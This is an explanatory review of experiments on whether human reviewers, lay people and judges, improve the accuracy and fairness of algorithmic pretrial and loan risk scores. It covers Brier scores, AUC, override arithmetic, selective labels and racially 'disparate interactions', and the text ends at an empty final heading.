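# Experiments on whether human reviewers improve algorithmic risk assessments

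## What reviewers of risk scores do and how their work is measured

A risk assessment, or risk score, is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person is to do something unwanted. In American courts, it is usually an estimate of how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Lenders use scores to estimate whether an applicant will default, or fail to repay. Some welfare agencies use scores too. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) mentions tools that guide child welfare interventions based on a child's risk of abuse or neglect.

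Where risk scores are used, a human reviewer usually makes the final prediction or decision. The reviewer looks at the case, usually with the algorithm's score beside it. Lawmakers in many places rely on reviewers to guard against bad scores, a policy that *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises. Since about 2018, researchers have run experiments to test whether reviewers make the results more accurate or fairer, first with lay people online and later with professionals and in working courts. Lay reviewers have mostly done worse than the algorithm alone, but some evidence from courts suggests that reviewers there improve on it.

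### One case file

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a pretrial algorithm with five inputs: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates. A hypothetical defendant might be a 29-year-old man arrested on a drug charge, with four earlier arrests, two convictions and one missed court date. His numbers are close to the averages for the defendants in their experiment, except that only 28% of those defendants had previously missed a court date.

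Green and Chen built the algorithm from US Department of Justice records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed court, were arrested again, or both. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the records to find which combinations of the five items were associated with these outcomes, and kept the rest for testing. For each new file, the model estimates the probability of at least one of these outcomes, which they rounded to the nearest 10%.

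Suppose the man's figure is 40%, meaning that roughly four in ten released defendants with the same score missed court or were arrested. That figure describes a group and doesn't explain why he missed his court date. According to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, most people who miss court aren't trying to avoid it, but may be homeless, lack child care or have forgotten.

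*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that most tools used in courts are older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide, is a points system. The PSA assigns points based on nine facts about a person's age, charge and record, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. APPR, an organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, explains the rules in *How the PSA Works*.

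The score for missing court uses only four facts: a charge already pending at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed court date. The man's convictions and missed court date would count towards it, but his age and drug charge would not. His four earlier arrests would matter only if one of them had left a charge pending.

A loan score works the same way but uses different inputs. Green and Chen built one in 2020 from 45,218 home improvement loans, using the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, monthly instalment and length.

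APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* advises courts to give the scores to the accused, the judge, the defence and the prosecution. The judge typically also sees the arresting officer's report, information about the strength of the evidence and the person's family, job and housing, and sometimes a statement from the victim. Some of this is private information, which the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give signs of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. They also warn that a judge's tiredness or a defendant's demeanour can sway the judgment without predicting anything.

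### Three arrangements

Researchers compare three ways of handling such a file. An unaided reviewer reads it without the score, and an assisted reviewer reads it with the score. With the algorithm alone, nobody reads the file and the score determines the decision.

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, 554 lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, each estimated the risk of 25 defendants. They were randomly assigned to see the algorithm's estimate or not. The table gives their average Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates, and their false positive rate, the share of defendants predicted to be high risk among those who would have caused no trouble.

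| Arrangement | Brier score (1 is best) | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided reviewer | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Assisted reviewer | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

On both measures, reviewers who were given the algorithm's score did better than unaided reviewers but worse than the algorithm alone. The score therefore improved the reviewers' assessments, but their involvement made the results worse than the algorithm's own.

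*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some bail cases and not in others. Automatically following the recommendation tended to give worse results than the judge's own decisions, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

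### The arithmetic of overriding

An assisted reviewer's results differ from the algorithm's only where the reviewer overrides it by making a different prediction. For a yes/no prediction, the effect of an override is easy to count.

Suppose an algorithm predicts whether each of 100 defendants will miss court and gets 30 wrong. A reviewer then overrides 20 of the predictions. Because each prediction is yes or no, an override corrects a wrong prediction and makes a right one wrong. Accuracy therefore rises only if more than 10 of the 20 overridden predictions were wrong. If exactly 10 were wrong, the total stays at 30 errors. If 14 were wrong, it falls to 22, and if 8 were wrong, it rises to 34.

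Overrides reduce the number of wrong predictions only if more than half of them land on errors, however many overrides there are and however good the algorithm is. A reviewer who picked 20 cases blindly would hit about 6 errors and end with 38 wrong predictions. The reviewer who hits 8 has some skill at spotting mistakes but still raises the number of wrong predictions from 30 to 34. Suppose this reviewer would have got 40 cases wrong without the score. As in the table above, the score has then cut the errors to 34, but following it every time would have cut them to 30.

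A more accurate algorithm leaves reviewers less room to improve on it. If it errs on only 10 of the 100 cases, a reviewer who overrides 20 can at best match its accuracy, by correcting all 10 errors and introducing 10 new ones. That override rate is plausible, since in the data of Ben-Michael and colleagues the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was available.

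This count treats all errors as equal, which a court may not want to do. If the court considers jailing a harmless person twice as bad as releasing someone who then misses court, overriding "high risk" predictions is better than following them when more than a third of them are wrong.

Reviewers can most obviously improve on a risk score by using information it leaves out. For example, a judge has reason to override a score after learning that the defendant missed his court date because he was in hospital. Two habits make reviewers worse at choosing when to override. Automation bias means following a machine's advice without weighing the evidence against it. Green and Chen, summarising older psychological research, describe people who fail to notice that a system has gone wrong, and people who act on its advice although other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion means discounting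 a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. People forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than another person's.

In the example, reviewers with automation bias leave the 30 errors uncorrected, while those with algorithm aversion wrongly change some of the 70 correct predictions. Experimenters can measure how much a score influences reviewers, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted), but high influence is bad only if the score is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence so far of over-reliance among judges.

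### Scoring a probability

Reviewers in many of these experiments give a percentage rather than a yes or a no, so the researchers need a measure that takes account of degrees. The Brier score, in the form that Green and Chen use, is

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the unwanted thing happened and 0 if it did not. (Textbooks often leave out the "1 minus", so that 0 is best.) For a defendant who does not offend and comes to court, a prediction of 0% earns 1, a prediction of 50% earns 0.75, and a prediction of 100% earns 0. The man's 40% would earn 0.84 if he caused no trouble and 0.64 if he did.

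The squaring rewards reviewers for reporting what they believe. Suppose a reviewer believes that the risk is 30%. Reporting 30% earns 0.91 seven times in ten and 0.51 three times in ten, an average of 0.79. Reporting 0% would average 0.70, and reporting 50% would average 0.75. In general, misreporting lowers the expected reward by the square of the distance between the report and the belief, so the best report is the belief itself. If the reward were instead 1 minus the unsquared gap, reporting 30% would average 0.58 and reporting 0% would average 0.70. A reviewer who wanted to earn the most would then report 0% for everyone whose risk they believed was below 50%. Green and Chen paid their participants a bonus based on the Brier score and explained why honest estimates would earn the most.

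Of the 500 defendants in the 2019 experiment, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. A reviewer who predicted 30% for all of them, without reading any files, would have scored 0.79, slightly better than the assisted reviewers and not far below the algorithm. Small differences between average scores therefore matter more than they seem to, and a reviewer can get a respectable Brier score without being able to distinguish defendants by risk.

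Typing 30% every time would also produce no false positives, as long as "high risk" means 50% or more. The man with 40% is low risk if the cut-off is 50% and high risk if it is 35%. Lowering the cut-off marks more harmless people as dangerous, but it also catches more of those who will cause trouble, so choosing a cut-off means judging which error is worse. Someone wrongly marked as high risk before trial may lose their job while in jail, and the error can also raise their chance of being convicted, as The Appeal notes.

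AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who did the unwanted thing, such as missing court, than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Giving everyone the same score yields an AUC of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect ranking yields 1. The pretrial algorithm from the 2019 experiment reached 0.67 and the loan algorithm 0.69, so each ranked about two in three such pairs correctly. These values are ordinary for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

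AUC depends only on how the scores rank people, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the scores' actual values. Scores are calibrated if about 10% of the people who score 10% go on to do the unwanted thing, and likewise for every other score. A reviewer can misread even a sound score when the tool reports a category instead of a percentage. The federal courts' pretrial tool, for example, sorts people into five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of people at level 5 pick up a new charge while on release, but a judge might guess that the level means a risk of 80% or more.

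A calibrated algorithm can still make errors at different rates across groups. Green and Chen found that their 2019 algorithm was well calibrated for both Black and white defendants, but at a 50% cut-off it wrongly marked 7.0% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 4.6% of white defendants. When the recorded outcome is more common in one group than in another, an algorithm generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

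### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these measures depend on what the person went on to do, which often can't be observed. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, no one can find out whether he would have come to court, and a rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to repay. This is called the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017).

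Outcomes are missing for only some of the disagreements between reviewer and algorithm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to test an algorithm against its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan and the algorithm predicted a default, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But there was no repayment record when the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved. Estimating the missing outcome from similar borrowers is risky, because the officer may have refused for a good reason that isn't in the file.

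Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released, so that every prediction had a known outcome. As a result, the defendants whom judges thought most dangerous are missing from both the training data and the test.

A working court cannot drop its jailed defendants in this way. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomly assign which cases come to the judge with a recommendation. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, so the unknown outcomes cancel out in a comparison of the judge's error rates with and without the tool. They do not cancel out in a comparison of the algorithm alone with the judge, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge did not. For that comparison, the method gives a range, with one end assuming that all of those people would have offended and the other that none would.

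## How well people predict risk without an algorithm's help

To find out whether people notice anything that a risk score misses, researchers have asked people to make predictions about defendants without seeing the score, then compared their errors with an algorithm's errors on the same defendants.

The best-known comparison is *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), by a student and a professor at Dartmouth College. It tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, on predicting recidivism (reoffending). COMPAS had scored more than a million people since 1998, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

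### The Florida experiment

The data covered 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included each person's record, COMPAS score and any new arrest within two years. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 of them at random and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and past offences. They paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk to read 50 descriptions each and predict, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's answer became the crowd's prediction. Another group of participants also learned the defendant's race.

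| Who predicts | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| One participant, on average | 62% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67.0% |
| Majority of 20 who knew the defendant's race | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Someone who answers "no" every time | 52% |

Dressel and Farid concluded that people without training in criminal justice could predict reoffending as accurately and as fairly as COMPAS. They also found that a formula with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, which they described as using 137. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, disputed that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

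The authors took the result as a reason to doubt that algorithms should predict reoffending at all. Dressel made a more modest claim in a talk two months later. According to the notes in Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, she stressed that neither people nor COMPAS predict well, and that both overestimated reoffending among Black defendants and underestimated it among white ones, even when the participants did not know anyone's race.

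### Why the vote of twenty flatters people

The 67% accuracy came from a group vote, but a judge at a bail hearing decides alone. The comparable accuracy for one unaided reviewer is 62%, three points below COMPAS.

Voting helps because it tends to cancel out individual errors, such as misreading a line or giving drug charges too much weight, though it doesn't remove errors that most people share. If 21 people were each right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right nearly nine times in ten. The real vote raised accuracy by only five points, and participants mostly made the same guesses. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed their answers and found that on average 80% of the 20 participants gave the same answer about a defendant.

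Accuracy also varied a lot from person to person. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) found that individuals ranged from 38% to 80% correct, and took this as a warning against relying on any one person. The range is weaker evidence for that warning than it seems, because with 50 answers each, luck alone would spread 400 equally skilled people from the low 40s to the low 80s.

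Bansak's main point concerns how well the crowd estimated probabilities, since courts use scores as degrees of risk. Bansak treated the share of yes votes as the crowd's estimate, so 16 yes votes out of 20 meant 80%. Too many of these estimates were near 0% or 100%. On the version of the Brier score where 1 is best, the crowd scored 0.760. Giving all 1,000 defendants the group's average risk of 48% would have scored 0.750. Two statistical models, one simple and one complex, beat the crowd on this measure. Their lead on plain accuracy was slight and depended on how Bansak estimated the uncertainty. Bansak grants that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities.

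### Feedback, base rates and fuller files

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the Florida experiment and then varied it, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a yes. The original result held up under the original conditions, but changing the conditions mostly favoured the algorithms.

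Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback from some randomly chosen participants. For the same 1,000 defendants, they also asked some participants to predict arrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer than arrest for any crime. The last column shows the results of a simple statistical model that they fitted to the facts in the descriptions.

| Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Fitted model |
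| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The 89% is less impressive than it seems, since answering "no" every time would have scored the same. But people without feedback did much worse, getting 40 in every 100 predictions wrong. At most 11 of those errors can be missed violent reoffenders, so at least 29 were false positives, about a third of the people who went on to commit no recorded violence. The instructions had repeatedly said that 11% reoffended violently. Psychologists call it base rate neglect when people hold on to their own idea of how common something is after being told the true figure. Feedback partly corrected this by teaching participants to say "yes" less often.

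Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think lay people probably did well in 2018 because they received feedback. The table only partly supports this. On the original question, participants scored two points lower without feedback. The even split of outcomes seems to have helped them more, since expecting about half of all defendants to reoffend is about right for new arrests in Broward County but far too high for violent ones.

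Farid rejected the criticism in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, saying that judges, prosecutors and probation officers accumulate information about people over years, and that feedback in an experiment stands in for this experience. Lin and colleagues answer that judges may never learn what became of the people they sentenced or released. They suggest that courts could have judges write down their risk estimates and later send them the outcomes. Judging by the experiment, this would correct a tendency to overestimate risk more readily than it would improve a judge's ability to tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

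In a third change, Lin and colleagues gave some participants more information about each person. The people being assessed came from two other groups, 311 under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 on probation in the southwest, and all had been scored with another widely used tool, the LSI-R. One set of participants saw only each person's age, sex and number of past arrests. Another set saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten factors that the LSI-R covers, such as work, drinking and criminal history.

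Given only the short descriptions, people ranked defendants by risk about as well as the fitted model. Fuller descriptions barely changed how well people did, but the model got better at ranking when given the same facts. Among the probationers, 9% of whom were incarcerated again, the half that participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who were, compared with 50% for a half picked at random. The riskier half by LSI-R score contained 74%, and the model's contained 80%. In the midwestern group the figures were closer together, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

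People in this experiment used the detailed file less effectively than the formula did, which bears on the common defence of human review that people can take in details a formula cannot. However, all ten factors came from the LSI-R's own checklist, so the experiment tested how well people combine facts the tool already uses, not whether they would notice something it leaves out.

Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, ran another survey on the Broward County defendants, also without feedback. Half of the participants were Black and half white, and each read a set with equal numbers of Black and white defendants and equal numbers who did and did not reoffend. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys but considerably fairer, meaning that error rates differed less between Black and white defendants. Participants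 of both races slightly favoured defendants of their own race. Biswas and colleagues attribute the gain in fairness to the balanced sets and the lack of feedback, but they changed both at once, so the survey cannot separate the two effects. Feedback might make people less fair, because it rewards them for learning which kinds of people the police arrest most.

Research beyond these surveys mostly agrees with Lin and colleagues. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments, found that tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than people judging without a set method. An older review of 136 studies of health and behaviour, cited by Tan and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, but the three studies of reoffending that measured accuracy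 found people and formulas about equally accurate.

### Whether two sets of errors can be combined

If a person and an algorithm are each right about 65% of the time but make mistakes on different defendants, a method that uses both might be more accurate than either alone. Tan and colleagues checked this by comparing the crowd's prediction from the 2018 experiment with COMPAS's prediction for every defendant.

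| | Crowd right | Crowd wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS right | 49.0% | 16.2% |
| COMPAS wrong | 15.9% | 18.9% |

(They put the crowd's accuracy at 64.9%, slightly below the original 67.0%.) The two disagreed on about a third of the defendants. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 81% of the time, because both were wrong about the other 19%.

If the crowd acted as a reviewer and overrode COMPAS at every disagreement, it would correct 15.9% of all predictions and change 16.2% from right to wrong. Accuracy would fall from 65.2% to 64.9%.

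Tan and colleagues trained models to tell good overrides from bad ones. Some models predicted reoffending from the facts about the defendant and both scores, while others predicted which score to trust. Among the 340 defendants on whom the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, COMPAS alone had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, and the crowd alone had 0.56. The best combined model reached 0.60 (±0.07), and a model that used the crowd's score and the facts but not COMPAS reached 0.59. With so few defendants, the test could have missed a modest gain, but it showed no sign of a large one.

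Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to similarities between the crowd and COMPAS. Both relied mainly on the number of prior offences, and then on age. In the easy cases, which both judged correctly, defendants expected to reoffend had 7.9 prior offences on average, and those expected not to had 0.34. The defendants whom both misjudged had records similar to everyone else's.

### A reviewer with the same file

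Improving on COMPAS with the same facts was bound to be hard. If, for example, 40% of defendants with identical files reoffend, nothing in the files shows which ones will, so the best estimate for each is 40%. If the algorithm already gives that estimate, a reviewer working from the same file can at best match it.

Real risk scores are imperfect, so reviewers have some room to improve on them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the fitted model was right for 68% of the Florida defendants and COMPAS for 65%. A reviewer who weighed the same facts as well as that model could have improved on COMPAS by a few percentage points, but a better formula could have done the same, and consistently for every defendant. Only a reviewer can add information missing from the file, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed court date, which separates people whose files look the same.

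Comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms therefore does not settle whether a person is worth consulting. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) asks whether experts add something that no algorithm could extract from the recorded facts, and notes that they may do so even when their own predictions are poor. A judge who predicts less accurately than the score for most defendants can still contribute by knowing a relevant fact missing from the records, such as the one about the hospital. The 2018 participants could not have shown such knowledge because they had only the descriptions.

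### What short profiles cannot show

Judges at a real hearing get much more information than the written profiles give online participants, and it is hard to say whether this makes their predictions more or less accurate. Lin and colleagues argue that the short profiles help people because they list only relevant facts in a fixed order, while judges also face material that is contradictory or irrelevant to risk. If so, judges without an algorithm would do worse than the online participants. But a hearing can also give judges private information that the profiles omit and that could make an override worthwhile.

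The participants were also amateurs. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) suggests that lay results can arguably serve as a benchmark for experts, but Tan and colleagues doubt that the task resembles anything Mechanical Turk workers do in daily life. Researchers cannot check this for these defendants because, as *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) notes, they have no predictions by judges for them. Comparisons with judges have to start from court records instead, which lack outcomes for jailed defendants.

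Finally, almost all these experiments counted an arrest as a crime. Some crimes lead to no arrest, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers on the 2020 experiment, told Scientific American that arrests for minor crime depend on where the police patrol, which is mostly in minority neighbourhoods. A model fitted to arrest records learns that pattern along with any real differences in behaviour, and both improve its score. A participant who read a string of petty arrests as a sign of heavy policing and lowered the estimate could be scored as less accurate, even if the new estimate was closer to the person's actual risk of committing a crime.

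## Experiments in which lay people are shown a pretrial risk score

Judges in courts that use a risk score usually see it before deciding, but the lay people who made predictions about the Broward County defendants were not shown a score. In *Disparate Interactions*, the experiment that Green and Chen ran in June 2018, some of the lay people were. Several later experiments build on its design or test whether its findings hold.

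### The 2018 experiment

Before they began, Green and Chen hypothesized that people who saw the score would predict less accurately than the algorithm and would be poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They also expected people to be especially likely to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

Participants read a tutorial on pretrial release and had to pass a comprehension test. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or needed more than three tries at the test, which left 554 people. Of these, 304 had been randomly assigned to see the algorithm's estimate and 250 to work without it. Each person read descriptions of 25 defendants, picked at random from the same 500, and estimated their risk in steps of ten percentage points. Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could compare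 the average estimates for each defendant with and without the score.

Each participant earned $2, plus up to 8 cents per prediction depending on its Brier score. Half finished within 12 minutes, including the tutorial and surveys, so they averaged less than half a minute per defendant.

The descriptions contained the algorithm's five inputs and two facts the algorithm lacked, the defendant's race and gender. Green and Chen had left these out of the algorithm, as developers commonly do, but included them in the descriptions because a judge would know them. Knowing a defendant's race could do little to improve on the scores, which were already well calibrated for both Black and white defendants. The experiment therefore shows how well people use a score when they have almost no information to add.

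### How much of the gap the score closed

Seeing the risk score raised participants' average Brier score from 0.756 to 0.786, closing about 59% of the gap to the algorithm's 0.807. For false positives, it closed 38% of the gap, or 2.9 of 7.6 points.

The score closed about the same share of the gap for Black defendants as for white defendants, but error rates for the two groups still differed widely. Participants who saw the score rated 18.3% of harmless Black defendants as high risk, compared with 9.0% of harmless white defendants.

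In the exit survey, 156 people described how they had used the score. About half started from the score and adjusted it, and over a third made their own estimate first and then took the score into account. Both groups averaged 0.79. The ten people who said they copied the score averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it averaged 0.77.

Over their 25 defendants, 23.7% of the assisted participants beat the algorithm, 12.2% tied with it and 64.1% did worse. Those who beat it may have been lucky rather than good at spotting its mistakes, because 25 cases is a small sample. For example, if every defendant's risk were 30% and the algorithm always predicted 30%, a participant who always predicted 40% for no good reason would still beat it whenever nine or more of the 25 missed court or were arrested. That would happen about one time in three.

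A later experiment found a smaller benefit. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked 531 people on Mechanical Turk to assess the risk of people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. Some participants gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. Their AUC rose from 60% to 63%, while the algorithm's was 70%. Their yes/no answers were right 56.7% of the time before they saw the score and 57.6% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm was right about 66% of the time.

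### Whether participants could judge the predictions

To correct a score, reviewers need some sense of when it is wrong and when they are wrong themselves. After the last defendant, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were in their own predictions and how accurate and fair they thought the algorithm was. More confident participants had made worse predictions, whether or not they had seen the score. Participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants, and their ratings of its fairness were not significantly related to the gap between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. They could, however, tell roughly how much the score had influenced them.

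The result on ratings of the algorithm is weaker than it seems, because everyone saw the same algorithm. Its average Brier score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants only because they were shown different defendants, and chance alone would produce a spread of about that size. Participants also did not learn what the defendants went on to do, so they had almost no way of knowing how well the algorithm had predicted for their set. To learn whether people can tell a good algorithm from a bad one, researchers would have to show them algorithms of different quality.

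The finding about self-confidence is stronger, and Fogliato and colleagues show how much it depends on feedback. Their participants learned the outcome after each of the first 14 cases, and those who thought they were doing well generally were (a correlation of 0.49). For the next 25 cases, the researchers showed the algorithm's estimates but stopped reporting outcomes, and the correlation disappeared. Participants believed they were right 66% of the time, up from 60%, although their accuracy stayed at 57.5%. The feedback may not have taught them much about predicting, since they could judge their accuracy by counting their correct answers. But judges rarely get such feedback, so their position is closer to that of the participants in the later cases.

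### Measuring how far a score moves people

Green and Chen calculated the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

influence = (assisted − unaided) ÷ (score − unaided)

where "assisted" and "unaided" are the average estimates of the people who did and did not see the score. Take the 29-year-old man whose score is 40%. If unaided participants put his risk at 60% on average and assisted participants put it at 48%, the score has moved people 12 points out of a possible 20, and its influence is 0.6. If the assisted average were also 60%, the influence would be 0, and if it were 40%, the influence would be 1.

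The measure becomes unstable when a participant's estimate is close to the score, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The researchers therefore left out 112 defendants for whom the two differed by less than five points. For the rest, the average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

The average conceals a difference by race, which the table shows alongside how often assisted participants departed from the score.

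| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence when the score was lower than the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was higher than the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Assisted participants went above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Assisted participants matched the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Assisted participants went below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

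When the score was lower than people's own estimate, it influenced their predictions equally for both races. A higher score had about a quarter more influence when the defendant was Black. Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for this pattern and the racial difference in how people departed from the score. Even a score calibrated for both groups can lead to unequal predictions if people respond to it differently depending on the defendant's race.

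The difference in influence is small when converted into predicted risk. If unaided participants put a man's risk at 30% and his score is 40%, the assisted estimate is 36.8% with an influence of 0.68 and 35.4% with an influence of 0.54. Scores above the unaided estimate raised participants' estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. That gap of 1.2 points was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was when they counted every prediction separately. It was concentrated among defendants whose score was about ten points above the unaided estimate.

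Some later accounts describe Green and Chen's finding too broadly. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, write that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and when it rated white defendants as low risk. Green and Chen's data support only the part about Black defendants, since low scores had the same influence for both races.

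### Counting the same record twice

The departures in the lower half of the table suggest a different explanation. Assisted participants' estimates averaged 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. Green and Chen found that participants tended to go above the score for younger defendants, those facing a violent charge, and those with more prior arrests and convictions or a missed court date. After they controlled for these characteristics, the defendant's race had no significant effect.

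The score already took all of those facts into account. The 29-year-old man's 40% reflects his four arrests, two convictions and missed court date. A participant who sees the 40% and raises it to 50% because of the four arrests has counted them twice. Black defendants in the sample had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for white defendants, and 33.0% had missed court before, compared with 19.3% of white defendants. Counting the record twice therefore raises estimates more often for Black defendants, even if the participant pays no attention to race.

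Double counting cannot fully explain the results, because race also affected the score's influence. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it influenced participants more for Black defendants, even after the researchers accounted for prior convictions and violent charges, which also increased its influence. One innocent explanation is that participants expected the police to arrest Black defendants more often. Green and Chen doubt this because nobody mentioned it in the exit survey. The score would also have already reflected such a pattern, because it was based on arrest records.

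The two mechanisms need different remedies. Telling reviewers which facts the score already includes might reduce double counting, but it would not stop reviewers from finding a warning more believable when the defendant is Black.

### A failed replication

Fogliato and colleagues found no disparate interactions in their Pennsylvania data. The score had about the same influence for Black and white offenders, including when it was higher than people's own estimate.

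The two results conflict less than they seem to. Green and Chen's difference of 0.68 against 0.54 has a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty if race made no difference. Fogliato and colleagues had decided in advance to accept only results with a p-value below 0.001, and they reported only whether each result passed. Green and Chen's finding would have failed that test, so a gap of similar strength could be present in the Pennsylvania data without appearing in the published results.

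The algorithms also differed. The Pennsylvania algorithm used race as an input because versions without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones.

By contrast, Green and Chen (2020) report in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that disparate interactions appeared again in a second set of experiments, which covered loans as well as pretrial release and tried several ways of presenting the score. The effect has therefore recurred in one team's work but not in another's, and where it appears in the 2018 data, it is modest.

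### When people answer yes or no

Green and Chen's participants relied heavily on the score, but the lay people in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi's *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019) mostly ignored the prediction they were shown. The researchers recruited 103 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. About three quarters of them said they had served on a jury. Each person read 50 of the Broward County cases that Dressel and Farid had used, and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

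Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), switching to the program's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Copying the program's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 68%.

Part of the reason is that people already agreed with the program in 72% of cases, so most of its advice gave them nothing to change. When they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer only about a fifth of the time. When the advice matched their first answer, they became about one point more confident on a seven-point scale. That added confidence isn't always warranted, since people and formulas tend to misjudge many of the same defendants.

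Relative to the number of disagreements, participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were more persuaded by advice to expect a new crime than by advice to expect none. Before seeing the advice, they predicted a crime where the program predicted none 1,149 times, and predicted none where the program predicted a crime 309 times. After the advice, these numbers fell by 18% and 26% respectively. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice to expect no new crime had the stronger effect, since 260 of the changes were towards "no" and 130 towards "yes". But participants had initially predicted too many crimes, so they had far more answers to change towards "no".

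Fogliato and colleagues found a larger imbalance in the same direction. Their participants saw the algorithm's percentage instead of a yes or no, so the researchers counted a figure above 50% as "yes" and one below as "no". Participants who had said "no" switched about half the time when the algorithm's figure implied "yes", but those who had said "yes" switched only 15% of the time when it implied "no". If reviewers in court behaved similarly, they would correct their missed offenders more readily than their false positives.

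### Why the two experiments disagree about reliance

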